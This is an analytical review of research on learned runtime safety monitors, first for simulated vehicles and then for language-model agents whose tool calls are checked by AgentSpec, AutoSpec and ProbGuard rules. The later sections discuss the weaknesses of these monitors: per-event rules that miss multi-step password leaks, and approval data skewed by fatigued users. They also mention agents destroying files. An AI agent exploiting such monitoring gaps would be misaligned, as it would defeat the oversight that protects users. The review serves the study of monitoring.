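One of the lead-follower formulas is "eventually, at step 321 or later, the number of black pixels stays below 37.6 for the rest of the run". Nesterini and colleagues say this matches their intuition that the follower should not get too close to any black object. The leading car in the simulation is black, and dark boxes confuse the camera.

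On any record longer than 321 steps, the formula's temporal operators reduce to a check on one image. The formula holds exactly when the last image, taken 100 steps before the end, has fewer than 38 black pixels. This is because "stays below 37.6 for the rest of the run" always includes the last recorded moment, and "eventually" lets the rest of the run be as short as that moment.

On the road, nobody knows when a run is 100 steps from its end, so a car would have to evaluate the formula repeatedly. From step 321 onwards, this amounts to raising an alarm whenever 38 or more black pixels are in view. In the test, each monitor gave only one verdict per run. Runs last 1,748 steps on average, and with a verdict at every step, the number of safe runs that trigger a false alarm could rise but not fall. The estimate of 0.9% is therefore probably too low for continuous use.

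If a run has no fixed end, the formula is not even a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. No finite beginning of a run can prove a violation, because the black pixels might still disappear for good. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic*, avoid this by limiting how far into the future a formula may refer. In one of their examples, the shortest formula that separates good driving from bad is "the brake comes on within three seconds", applied at every moment. A monitor may have to wait three seconds to judge it. A longer formula, "if an obstacle is too close, the brake comes on within one second", needs a wait of only one second and also takes the obstacle into account. For some sets of runs, however, no formula within the limit separates good from bad.

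The published traffic-cone formula can be simplified by removing a part about images with fewer than zero orange pixels, which don't exist. It then requires the second-largest box drawn by the object detector to have a size of at least 373.9 towards the end of the record. Nesterini and colleagues suggest that unsafe runs violate the formula because the car has not yet recognised all three cones. If they are right, this formula is better than the black-pixel one because it detects a failure of the learned component itself. However, it still assumes a scene with several cones. On a road with a single cone, there might be no second box, and the monitor would raise an alarm however well the car was driving.

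### The same formulas on another road

The number of black pixels is a proxy for being close to something the car might hit. Behind a white van, the follower could close in until the van filled the image, and the count might stay near zero. At night or in a tunnel, much of the image is dark, so the alarm would sound almost constantly. A new camera with twice as many pixels in each direction would record about four times as many black pixels in the same scene, so the formula would no longer be reliable. The proxy can also fail in the original simulation, when the follower loses the leader and drifts away with nothing dark in front of it. The black pixel count then falls, yet the rule labels the run unsafe once the distance reaches 15 metres. It would be useful to know whether the 16 missed runs were of this kind or involved boxes of other colours.

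The label's second proxy is a 15-metre limit, which stands in for hitting an obstacle. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, a car covers 15 metres in half a second. Drivers who keep a two-second gap at that speed stay 60 metres behind the car ahead. The rule would label all their runs unsafe and tailgating at 10 metres safe, so a miner trained on these labels would learn to raise an alarm at good driving.

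The black-pixel proxy is easier to notice than the 15-metre limit. Anyone who reads "black pixels" in a formula can ask whether it works for white vans. The 15-metre limit doesn't appear in the learned formula, so a reader who wants to question it has to check the labelling rule.

A simulator can record collisions directly, so this second proxy is avoidable. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, using a simulated city with pedestrians and other cars. Their rule is that the car must never crash and never leave its lane for more than 30 steps. The crash condition needs no distance limit, and it would apply unchanged on a motorway.

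Another improvement would be to put different kinds of failure in separate classes. The lead-follower rule puts "too close" and "too far" into one unsafe class, so the scores don't show which of them a formula predicts. Nesterini's dissertation, *Specification mining for cyber-physical systems* (2025), also presents a way to fit formulas that sort runs into more than two classes, for example to recognise several kinds of failure at once. Separate classes for the two distances would make it easier to see that counting black pixels can warn of only one of them.

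### How the researchers defend the method

Nesterini and colleagues make two points relevant to proxies. First, the user chooses the vocabulary and can leave out signals with no understandable connection to safety. Second, the formulas are short, so people can inspect them. By contrast, the ensemble of decision trees for the lead-follower scenario had between one and two hundred nodes, and a black-pixel limit among them would be very hard to find.

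Both points are fair, but neither removes the difficulty. Somebody included the number of black pixels in the vocabulary, which was sensible for a simulation with a black car and dark boxes. It becomes a bad choice only on a road the user did not have in mind. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor is valid only if the step that turns physical states into observable events is correct. As for length, the finished monitor adds up the margins of ten formulas, and a reader may understand each formula and still not foresee the total. Whether people judge even single formulas correctly is a separate question.

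The researchers expect the monitors to keep performing well in noisier, real environments, because the formulas describe abstract properties of the system and do not overfit. They cite the stable scores across their scenarios and data sets. But all of those data sets came from the same two simulated scenes, so the scores are not evidence of how the monitors would perform in other situations, such as behind a white van. The researchers acknowledge that they studied one domain with synthetic data, that the choice of signals may affect the conclusions, and that they have yet to study whether outsiders understand the formulas.

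### Letting the learner choose its runs

Nesterini and colleagues learned from a fixed set of runs, which they also name as a limitation. They plan to move to active learning, in which the algorithm chooses the most useful runs to add. This suits a simulator, where unsafe runs are rare but users can generate more.

Hazem Torfah and Sanjit Seshia, two of the co-authors, had earlier worked with others on monitors that predict when a car is about to leave its operational design domain, the conditions under which using a learned component does not endanger the system. They searched for counterexamples to each draft monitor and used them to refine it. The resulting monitors were decision trees with hundreds of nodes, so the later work turned to short formulas.

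*Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (Junges, Seshia and Torfah, 2025) describes learning a monitor through two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one sequence of observations should raise an alarm. In an equivalence query, which is much harder to answer, the learner asks whether a draft monitor is right about all sequences and receives a counterexample if it is not.

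van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, answer both exactly, provided that someone supplies a complete probabilistic model of the system and its sensors. In their toy example, a sensor recognises a dry road but can't distinguish ice from having left the road. After the readings dry, icy, icy, the probability that the car is off the road is 13/22, or 59%. If the limit is 25%, the monitor must raise an alarm. Their prototype found monitors that are provably correct on 10²² observation sequences. The proof concerns the model, however, and nobody has such a model for a camera in city traffic.

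In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) show that the model can also be learned from simulations, for example of an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway. Their model gives each transition between states a range of probabilities, which is wide where the simulator has produced few examples. For any sequence of observations, the algorithm calculates the lowest and highest risk that these ranges allow. If the two are far apart, it runs more simulations near that sequence. The finished monitor reports the highest risk, so a lack of data causes false alarms more often than missed dangers. In a test with two robots, a monitor that used single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while the one that used ranges almost never did.

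Luque-Cerpa and colleagues use active learning for a different decision. Their car has several neural networks for steering, each trained in different conditions, and the monitor picks the one most likely to be safe in the current weather, light and traffic. During training, the algorithm repeatedly simulates the combination of network and conditions whose outcome is most uncertain. If no network seems safe enough, the monitor hands over to a slow but reliable controller. In one experiment with 15 specialised networks, averaging their outputs broke the safety rule in more than half of the steering runs and almost 90% of the runs with pedestrians. When the learned monitor was allowed up to 30% unnecessary handovers, as many as 80% of the steering runs and 70% of the runs with pedestrians were safe.

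Here, too, the result depends on the vocabulary. The monitor could not reliably distinguish heavy rain at noon from heavy rain at sunset, but this mattered little in that case because the networks trained for the two conditions performed about equally well.

Active learning takes the label as given, so with the 15-metre rule it would request more runs in which the follower falls behind. It also works poorly when violations are very rare. On the largest airport models, Skurka and colleagues found that all the monitors, including their own, gave risk estimates far from the ideal. They suspect that they stopped refining the model too early and had too few violations to learn from.

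## Safe demonstrations: what a learned constraint describes

The monitors for the simulated cars learned from labelled unsafe runs. Nobody can stage such runs on a public road, and safe runs alone never rule out the formula "true". Inverse constraint learning also uses the expert's goal. If a driver who wants the shortest route through a forest makes a detour around one spot, something there was probably worth avoiding.

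*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) includes a small example of how much knowing the expert's goal narrows the possible constraints. An expert takes the shortest permitted path across a grid of 25 cells, some of which are forbidden. After four demonstrations, 256 sets of forbidden cells are consistent with the safe paths alone. But any shorter path to the same destination must cross at least one forbidden cell, or the expert would have taken it. With this information, only three sets remain.

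The method outputs a set of states to avoid, so a monitor could check the property "always, the state is outside this set". Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, argue that this set contains every state from which the car can no longer avoid the tree, as well as the tree itself.

### A game between two programs

The algorithm is a game between a policy player and a constraint player. The policy player controls a simulated car and maximises a known reward, such as one for reaching a destination quickly. The constraint player decides which states are forbidden, starting with none.

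1. The policy player learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible without entering forbidden states. In the first round it drives straight through the tree.
2. The constraint player compares the states this policy visits with the states the expert visited, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. States that only the policy visits become forbidden.
3. The policy player learns again under the new constraint. If the forbidden zone covers only the middle of the trunk, the car now clips the side, and the constraint player extends the zone.

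J(π, f) is the total of a function f along the runs of a policy π. The policy player maximises J(π, reward) while keeping J(π, constraint) below a small limit. The constraint player picks the constraint with the largest J(π, constraint) − J(expert, constraint), averaged over the rounds so far and over all tasks. Each task has a start and a destination, and all tasks share one constraint. Having many tasks helps because a place that was merely out of the way on one trip will lie on the route of another.

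Because all the crashes happen in simulation, the method needs no recorded accidents, but the simulated car must move like the expert's car.

### Already crashed, or bound to crash

The failure set contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as the car touching the tree. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which failure is inevitable, including the failure set itself. Engineers compute it by starting from the failure set and working backwards in time, hence the name. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) makes the same distinction between a collision-free robot, which touches nothing now, and a safe robot, which some permitted control keeps collision-free from now on.

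A car driving towards a wall at speed *v*, with braking deceleration *a*, needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 400/16 = 25 metres. The failure set is "distance 0", and at this deceleration the tube is "distance less than *v*²/16". *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) uses the same stopping-distance relation to cap the speed of a learned driving model.

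These sets give two properties, "always, distance greater than 0" and "always, distance at least *v*²/16". A complete run of this car satisfies both or neither, because once the car is inside the tube it will hit the wall. Monitors for the two properties differ only in when they raise the alarm. If the car approaches at a steady 20 m/s, a monitor for the tube raises the alarm 25 metres before the wall, and a monitor for the failure set raises it on impact.

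Qadri and colleagues prove the general version as a lemma. An expert who maximises some goal while avoiding the failure set has exactly the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube. The proof has two steps:

- A policy that never fails never enters the tube, because every run from there ends in failure.
- A policy that never enters the tube never fails, because the failure set is part of the tube.

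The two experts may therefore choose from the same policies, and they have the same goal, so no number of recorded safe runs can show which set each had in mind.

The lemma assumes that every state in the tube leads to failure, which recorded runs do not guarantee. A recording that stops a second before a crash looks safe, although its last states lie in the tube. The tube also includes states that lead to failure only under the worst disturbance, such as wind or poor friction. A driver who takes a bend too fast for ice, but finds no ice, passes through the tube unharmed. If the demonstrations include such lucky runs, the learned set can be smaller than the tube.

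### The theorem and its assumptions

The lemma alone leaves open which of the two sets the algorithm will return. Qadri and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions it returns the tube after a single round. A perfectly trained classifier gives each state the score

log(how often the policy player visits it / how often the expert visits it).

If a state accounts for 2% of the policy player's time and 1% of the expert's, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the expert never visits it, the score is infinite. Under the theorem, only states with an infinite score are forbidden. The expert never enters the tube, so every state in it is forbidden. The expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, so the scores there are finite.

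That last step depends on the strong assumption that the expert and the policy player both maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, which gives each some chance of trying everything not forbidden to it. The theorem also assumes exact solutions to both players' problems. The paper calls its other assumptions "fairly mild", but concedes that such complete coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. Using many tasks relaxes the coverage requirement, since only the combined demonstrations have to cover the safe states.

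Human drivers don't visit every safe state. If no demonstration crosses an empty car park and the policy player takes a short cut through it, the car park gets the same infinite score as the tree. The learned set then consists of the tube plus whatever safe places the experts didn't visit, and a monitor will raise false alarms in those places.

### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested the claim on a simulated car, described by its position and heading, with a round obstacle of radius 1. The car has an agile version and a sluggish version, and both move forward at 0.6 by default. The agile car can raise or lower its speed by up to 1.5 and the sluggish car by up to 0.7, and they also differ in how fast they can turn. A disturbance pushes the car at up to 0.6 in each direction. The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance can push it forward,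 while the sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1.

For each version, the researchers trained expert policies that were given the obstacle's location, and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and destinations. The learning algorithm received the demonstrations but no information about the obstacle. Separately, the researchers calculated the true tubes with a standard solver on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states.

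The sluggish car had the larger tube, and the algorithm learned a larger forbidden set for it. In both cases the learned set looked similar to the tube. The researchers attribute the errors to states that the demonstrations did not cover. They limited the number of tasks because the policy player has to be retrained for each one, which takes a lot of computation.

The experiment gives modest support from one simple system and is less convincing than the mathematical argument. The paper also reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores, but according to the caption, these use the true failure set as the reference, not the tube. The scores therefore don't directly measure what the theorem predicts, so the experimental support comes mostly from the visual comparison.

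The experiment offers a plausible explanation of why earlier researchers missed the difference. They often used agile systems, which can stop or turn away almost instantly. For such systems the tube is hardly larger than the failure set, so an algorithm that learns the tube appears to have learned the failure set.

### Why an early warning needs the tube

Learning the tube is an advantage for a monitor on the car that produced the data, because an alarm that sounds only on impact is too late to be useful. Qadri and colleagues point out that inverse constraint learning can be used to calculate tubes without knowing the failure set. The standard solvers need the failure set as input, and Derajić notes that they become impractical beyond about five or six state variables.

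*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds on this result. It uses a learned constraint to label the states of new simulated runs as safe or unsafe, then trains a safety filter on those labels. The filter changes a controller's commands as little as possible while keeping the system in the safe set. For comparison, the paper also trains the same kind of filter on the true labels.

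| System | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked well for the pendulum and the car. For the drone, they led to more than ten times as many collisions, though a slower training procedure reduced the collision rate to 9.3%. The coverage problem arose with the robot that can stop at once. Its demonstrations all passed close to the obstacle, so the algorithm also forbade the open space further away. Yang and Sibai also found the filter highly sensitive to the cutoff score above which a state counts as unsafe, and they set it separately for each system.

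### The same limit on another vehicle

The tube depends on the vehicle. Suppose a loaded van brakes at only 4 m/s² and so needs 400/8 = 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor using the limit learned from the car will raise its alarm 25 metres before the wall. Even with immediate full braking, the van will hit the wall at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 25), or about 14 m/s. If the car's monitor uses the van's limit instead, it will raise an alarm at 50 metres, 25 metres earlier than the car needs. Every ordinary stop that begins between 50 and 25 metres from the wall will then cause a false alarm.

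Qadri and colleagues also discuss transfer, but for a different use, which is training a new driving policy under a constraint learned on another vehicle. They do not test this. A constraint that is too small does little harm, because a policy can plan ahead. If only the wall itself is forbidden, the van's policy will learn to brake 50 metres before it. A constraint from a less agile vehicle is too large and makes the new policy overcautious.

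The paper also predicts overcaution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile vehicle to a sluggish one, such as from the car to the van, but this does not follow if the car's tube lies inside the van's, as the paper assumes. A van outside its own tube can stay outside it, and therefore outside the car's tube too. For example, if the van brakes fully from 50 metres, it has 12.5 metres left when it has slowed to 10 m/s, and the car's limit at that speed is 6.25 metres. The car's constraint is therefore harmless for training the van's policy but dangerous in the van's monitor, which only compares the current state with the limit.

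The limit can become wrong even for the same model of vehicle. If the brakes deliver a fixed maximum force, doubling the mass halves the deceleration and increases the car's braking distance from 25 metres to 50. Worn brakes or a wet road have a similar effect. A software update that delays braking by half a second adds 10 metres at 20 m/s.

Replacing the controller is a subtler change, and it matters most for learned systems. The tube is calculated for the best driving the vehicle is capable of. A newly trained network that brakes late or never brakes harder than 4 m/s² can crash from states well outside the tube. If the monitor's alarm triggers a separate emergency brake, the limit has to be set for what that brake can do. If the alarm only alerts the network, the limit has to be set for the network's own behaviour, and engineers have to check it again after each retraining.

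*ILCL* (2025) learns temporal-logic constraints from demonstrations and tests them in new, randomly generated environments. Success in these tests would show that a constraint works on another map, but would not be evidence that it works with different brakes.

### Recovering the failure set

An engineer with a mixed fleet would prefer to learn the failure set once and then calculate each vehicle's tube from it. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. Each tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too.

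With the car and the van, however, taking the intersection gains nothing. At 20 m/s, the states forbidden for both are those closer than 25 metres, which is already the car's limit. When the tubes are nested, their intersection is simply the tube of the most agile vehicle. Intersection helps more when the vehicles have different strengths, such as when one brakes well and another swerves well.

An engineer who knows the braking rates can do better by extrapolating. Stopping distance is proportional to 1/*a*, so the limits of 50 and 25 metres, plotted against 1/*a*, lie on a line that reaches zero for infinitely strong brakes. This means the danger is at the wall. If the limits were 53 and 28 metres, the line would reach 3 metres instead, and the engineer should look for a hazard such as a ditch 3 metres in front of the wall.

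Research on learning rewards supports a similar idea. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work showed learned rewards can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Their algorithm reduces the number of demonstrations needed by selecting the dynamics under which the expert should demonstrate next.

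Slow driving also reveals the failure set, at least for vehicles that can stop. At 1 m/s, the car's tube extends only 6 centimetres from the wall, so parking manoeuvres show almost exactly where the wall is. If the vocabulary contains distance but not speed, the algorithm will learn from a single car parked 10 centimetres from the wall that 10 centimetres is safe. The resulting limit transfers to the van but gives neither vehicle a useful warning. Qadri and colleagues propose learning from features that do not depend on a vehicle's dynamics. To get demonstrations close to the boundary, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses starts and destinations for which the best route is likely to run along the forbidden set.

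Another approach, from Chou and colleagues, uses the vehicle's known dynamics to generate paths that the vehicle could have followed to the same destination and that score better on the expert's objective than the path the expert took. Each of these paths must pass through the failure set itself, because a vehicle that enters the tube cannot reach the destination safely. Under certain conditions on the grid and the forbidden set, every state that the algorithm marks as certainly unsafe is in the failure set.

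The method can identify only an outer shell of that set, no thicker than the distance the vehicle covers in one time step. A complete shell would be enough for a monitor, since a vehicle can't get inside without first landing in the shell. In practice the shell has gaps. If the cost is path length, for instance, the algorithm often can't confirm the cells along a long straight wall, because no shorter path touches just one of them.

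Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, drop the requirement of known dynamics. They learn the dynamics from the safe runs, randomly vary short stretches of the expert's driving in the learned model, and treat stretches that score better than the expert's as violations. A car still doing 20 m/s at 15 metres from the wall has made more progress than an expert who braked, without touching anything. Comparing scores alone would therefore forbid part of the tube. To prevent this, they assign a value of minus infinity in their proof to any stretch that ends where a violation can no longer be avoided. A stretch can then score better than an optimal expert's only if the stretch itself breaks the constraint.

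The working algorithm only approximates this rule. It estimates the value of a final position from the expert's own runs, which contain no hopeless positions, and it penalises the whole stretch instead of the moment of violation. The learned set could therefore still extend into the tube. On four mazes, the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also used possibly unsafe data. But Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap for a robot at rest, where the tube and the failure set coincide, so we can't tell from the score which of the two their method learned.

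If the expert uses a safety filter, the filter's corrections can reveal the obstacle directly. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider robots that carry furniture together when only one of them knows about an obstacle. An observer sees the robot's intended command and the filter's corrected version. For a round obstacle, the difference between the two gives its direction, and the filter's known formula gives its distance. The answer is unique if the filter is intervening, the robot can accelerate in every relevant direction, and the observer knows the obstacle's radius and how strict the filter is. A developer can log both commands for a robot, but recordings of human drivers contain only the steering and braking that happened, not what the driver would have done without the obstacle.

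## Language-model agents: rules revised from annotated runs

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a program that runs code, an email account or the controls of a household robot. Its trace lists these calls and their results. Many agents ask the user for permission before a risky action, so their traces, unlike driving data, can also contain a person's verdict on a proposed action.

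In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a method for revising experts' safety rules using runs that people have marked safe or unsafe. They argue that the rules need revising because developers keep changing the model, tools and prompts while the rules stay fixed.

### The experts' rules

The experts' rules are in AgentSpec, a language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in *AgentSpec* (2025). Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. For example, before the agent transfers money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, prompt the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the language model reconsider its plan. The conditions are yes/no predicates, and a programmer has to write a small function for each one.

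A rule that blocks destructive commands enforces the safety property "always, no destructive command".

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, and those for household robots had 96% precision but only 71% recall.

### How AutoSpec revises a rule

AutoSpec repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current rules on every labelled trace and collects the false alarms and misses.
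2. It uses inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples, to find the shortest combination of predicates that is true of the misses but not of the false alarms. It then ranks the predicates by how cleanly they separate the two groups.
3. It turns the best predicates into edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, drop a condition, or add a new rule. False alarms call for a narrower rule and misses for a broader one.
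4. It scores each edited rule set on the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it improves on the current set. The score is F1. Ties go to the set with higher precision, then to the one with fewer remaining errors, then to the one with fewer rules.

The loop ends when the score reaches a target, when no edit improves it, or when the rounds run out.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a rule that blocks destructive commands. Suppose, with invented counts, that 20 of 40 runs are unsafe. The rule catches 18 unsafe runs and raises 12 false alarms, so its precision is 18/30 = 0.60, its recall is 18/20 = 0.90 and its F1 score is 0.72. In nine of the false alarms, the agent deleted only temporary files, so AutoSpec tries the rule "block destructive commands unless the file is temporary". If the new rule still catches the same 18 unsafe runs, three false alarms remain, precision rises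 to 18/21 = 0.86 and F1 to 0.88, and AutoSpec keeps the edit.

In the two missed runs, the agent deleted whole folders with the Python function shutil.rmtree, which the "destructive" predicate doesn't recognise. AutoSpec adds a second rule that blocks this function. If that causes no new false alarms, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.93. The exception for temporary files applies only to the first rule, so the second will raise a false alarm if the agent later uses shutil.rmtree to delete a temporary folder. None of the 40 runs contained this case, so the score doesn't reflect it.

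### Results on 291 traces

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on traces from two domains. In 191 traces, an agent ran Python code. The 91 unsafe ones came from a benchmark covering 25 kinds of risk, and a language model generated the 100 safe ones. Another 100 traces, 52 of them unsafe, came from simulated household robots. AutoSpec needed four rounds for the code rules and five for the household rules.

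| Method | Code: F1 | Code: false alarms / misses | Household: F1 | Household: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rules | 0.70 | 31 / 1 | 0.49 | 0 / 35 |
| Language model as classifier | 0.81 | 0 / 12 | 0.88 | 9 / 4 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0.48 | 0 / 26 | 0.67 | 0 / 26 |
| Random edits | 0.69 | 32 / 1 | 0.49 | 0 / 35 |
| AutoSpec | 0.98 | 2 / 0 | 0.93 | 4 / 3 |

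The experts' code rules were too broad and their household rules too narrow, and AutoSpec improved both. In the code domain, false alarms fell from 31 to 2, which is the reported reduction of up to 94%. In the household domain, false alarms rose from zero to four, a small increase given that the revised rules caught 32 more unsafe runs.

The paper describes these as scores on held-out traces, but the 0.98 and 0.93 are probably scores on the training data. AutoSpec's F1 scores are identical to those the paper gives for the traces it learned from. The household rows each add up to 52 unsafe runs, which is every unsafe run in the data set. In the code domain, the other methods' figures imply 38 unsafe runs, while AutoSpec's imply 48.

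In a separate experiment that better shows how the rules do on new tasks, Ma and colleagues learned rules from 70% of the tasks and tested them on the other 30%. F1 was 0.96 for code and 0.84 for the household robots. The code rules raised no false alarms but missed one unsafe run in twelve. The robot rules had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.89. With 30 test runs, this most likely means they missed two of 18 unsafe runs and raised false alarms on four of 12 safe ones. That is still much better than the experts' household rules, which missed two thirds of the unsafe runs, but a robot that halts in a third of its harmless tasks would be frustrating to use.

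The safe code runs may also have made the test too easy. The prompts called for harmless operations that resembled the unsafe ones but did not trigger the security predicates. Since AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates, false alarms should be rarer in these runs than in ordinary work. The experts' rules still raised 31 false alarms, however, so the prompts did not fully succeed.

The logic programming clearly helps. In the paper's table, it raises the F1 score by about a factor of two for code and 1.4 for the household robots. The paper's headline figure, an F1 score up to 4.8 times higher than without it, comes from a run that started with a rule that never fired. The search is also fast, taking 20 seconds to complete for code and 12 for the household robots.

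Ma and colleagues also asked ten practitioners to compare AutoSpec's rules with the language-model classifier's explanations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rules scored 4.97 for ease of understanding, against 3.45 for the classifier. They scored 4.83 against 2.73 for ease of modification, and 4.80 against 2.77 for trust. One participant worried that small changes to the classifier's prompt might accidentally unblock dangerous calls. But the participants saw the correct label next to each decision, so the ratings don't show whether they would have noticed a wrong rule.

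### What the score accepts

AutoSpec's fourth step, called verification, checks the rules only on the labelled traces. A rule set that passes has made few errors on those traces, but passing proves nothing about new ones. The term comes from counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a verifier checks a candidate program against a specification on all inputs, but AutoSpec has no such specification. Ma and colleagues guarantee that, on the traces used for learning, the score never falls from one round to the next and no single edit can improve the final rules.

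F1 also weights misses and false alarms equally. In the invented example, suppose the exception for temporary files lets five more unsafe runs through, perhaps because some temporary folders held the only copy of someone's results. The rule now catches 13 unsafe runs, misses seven and raises three false alarms. Its F1 score is 26/36, or 0.722, slightly above the original 0.720. If AutoSpec finds no better edit, it will adopt this one, which removes nine needless prompts but allows five more folders to be destroyed.

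If a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the weighted error total rises from 212 to 703, and the loop should reject the edit. The loop would work just as well with this total as its score, although someone would have to choose the weight of 100. In the published tests, AutoSpec didn't make such a trade, because misses fell in both domains.

### An approval is not a safety label

Ma and colleagues suggest that the labels could come from ordinary use, because users already approve or reject the actions agents propose. In their experiments, however, people labelled the traces by hand specifically for the study. Approvals from ordinary use would take much less work to collect, but there is good evidence that they often reflect something other than safety.

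*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about how they grant permissions. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

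The prompts are part of the problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

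Suppose a developer approves three deletions of project folders just to make the prompts stop. The current rule flags all three, but they are labelled "safe", so AutoSpec counts three false alarms and searches for an exception that covers project folders. Further careless approvals would strengthen the case for the exception. A miner that learns from approvals treats commonly approved behaviour as safe, much as early specification miners treated common behaviour as correct.

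Rejections are ambiguous too. A user may reject a harmless command because it wastes time, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach. Interruptions may be more informative, because a user who interrupts has at least noticed something, whereas automatic approval requires no attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

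Engineers can still use approvals as a source of suggested edits, provided that an engineer decides whether to adopt each edit. An exception such as "unless the folder belongs to a project" is short, and a reader would probably question it. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) found that when a language model revised driving rules with little evidence, the revisions could be unjustified even though a grammar prescribed their form. Some language models also made syntax errors or wrote overly cautious rules that risked overfitting to the data.

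### What the predicates can express

AutoSpec can only combine predicates that somebody has programmed, and it had between 16 and 24 in each domain. If no predicate checks whether a file has a backup, AutoSpec can't learn a rule that allows deleting only backed-up files. Ma and colleagues argue that the errors left at the end of the loop show where a new predicate would help. This is an advantage over a classifier whose errors are hard to trace, but it works only for dangers that have already appeared in a labelled run. A written security policy might list others, but turning its sentences into formulas is a separate problem.

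Many dangers also come from a sequence of actions. An agent that reads a password file and then contacts an outside server can leak the password, even though each action may be harmless on its own. Ma and colleagues cite this danger as a reason fixed rules fall short, but their own rules check one event at a time. The learning step, as they describe it, requires all the predicates in a combination to hold at the same event, whereas in their example of a leak the predicates hold at different steps. Their rules would miss that leak unless a predicate tracked the agent's earlier actions. They allow such predicates and leave temporal operators such as "eventually" to future work. The code traces averaged 1.4 events, so they could hardly test sequences.

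### Predicting danger with a Markov chain

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) relies on experts to define unsafe states, but learns from recorded runs how likely the agent is to reach them. The experts choose predicates, and each combination of predicate values is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in those runs, and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. While the agent runs, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will never enter an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

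One of their rules is that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on finishes safely in 80% of cases and walks out in 20%. Once outside, it returns in time in 70% of cases and stays away too long in 30%. Let *k* be the probability of staying safe from inside the kitchen and *a* the probability from outside. Then

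*k* = 0.8 + 0.2*a* and *a* = 0.7*k*,

which gives *k* = 0.93 and *a* = 0.65. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.95, it intervenes whenever the stove is on.

Some possible moves may never occur in the recorded runs. For the household robots, ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every possible move. If the robot left a state 30 times and could have gone to any of four states, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%, instead of zero.

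The researchers tested household robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. Without a monitor, 40.6% of the runs were unsafe and the robots completed 59.4% of their tasks. The monitor could either stop the robot or add a warning to the language model's prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
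| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

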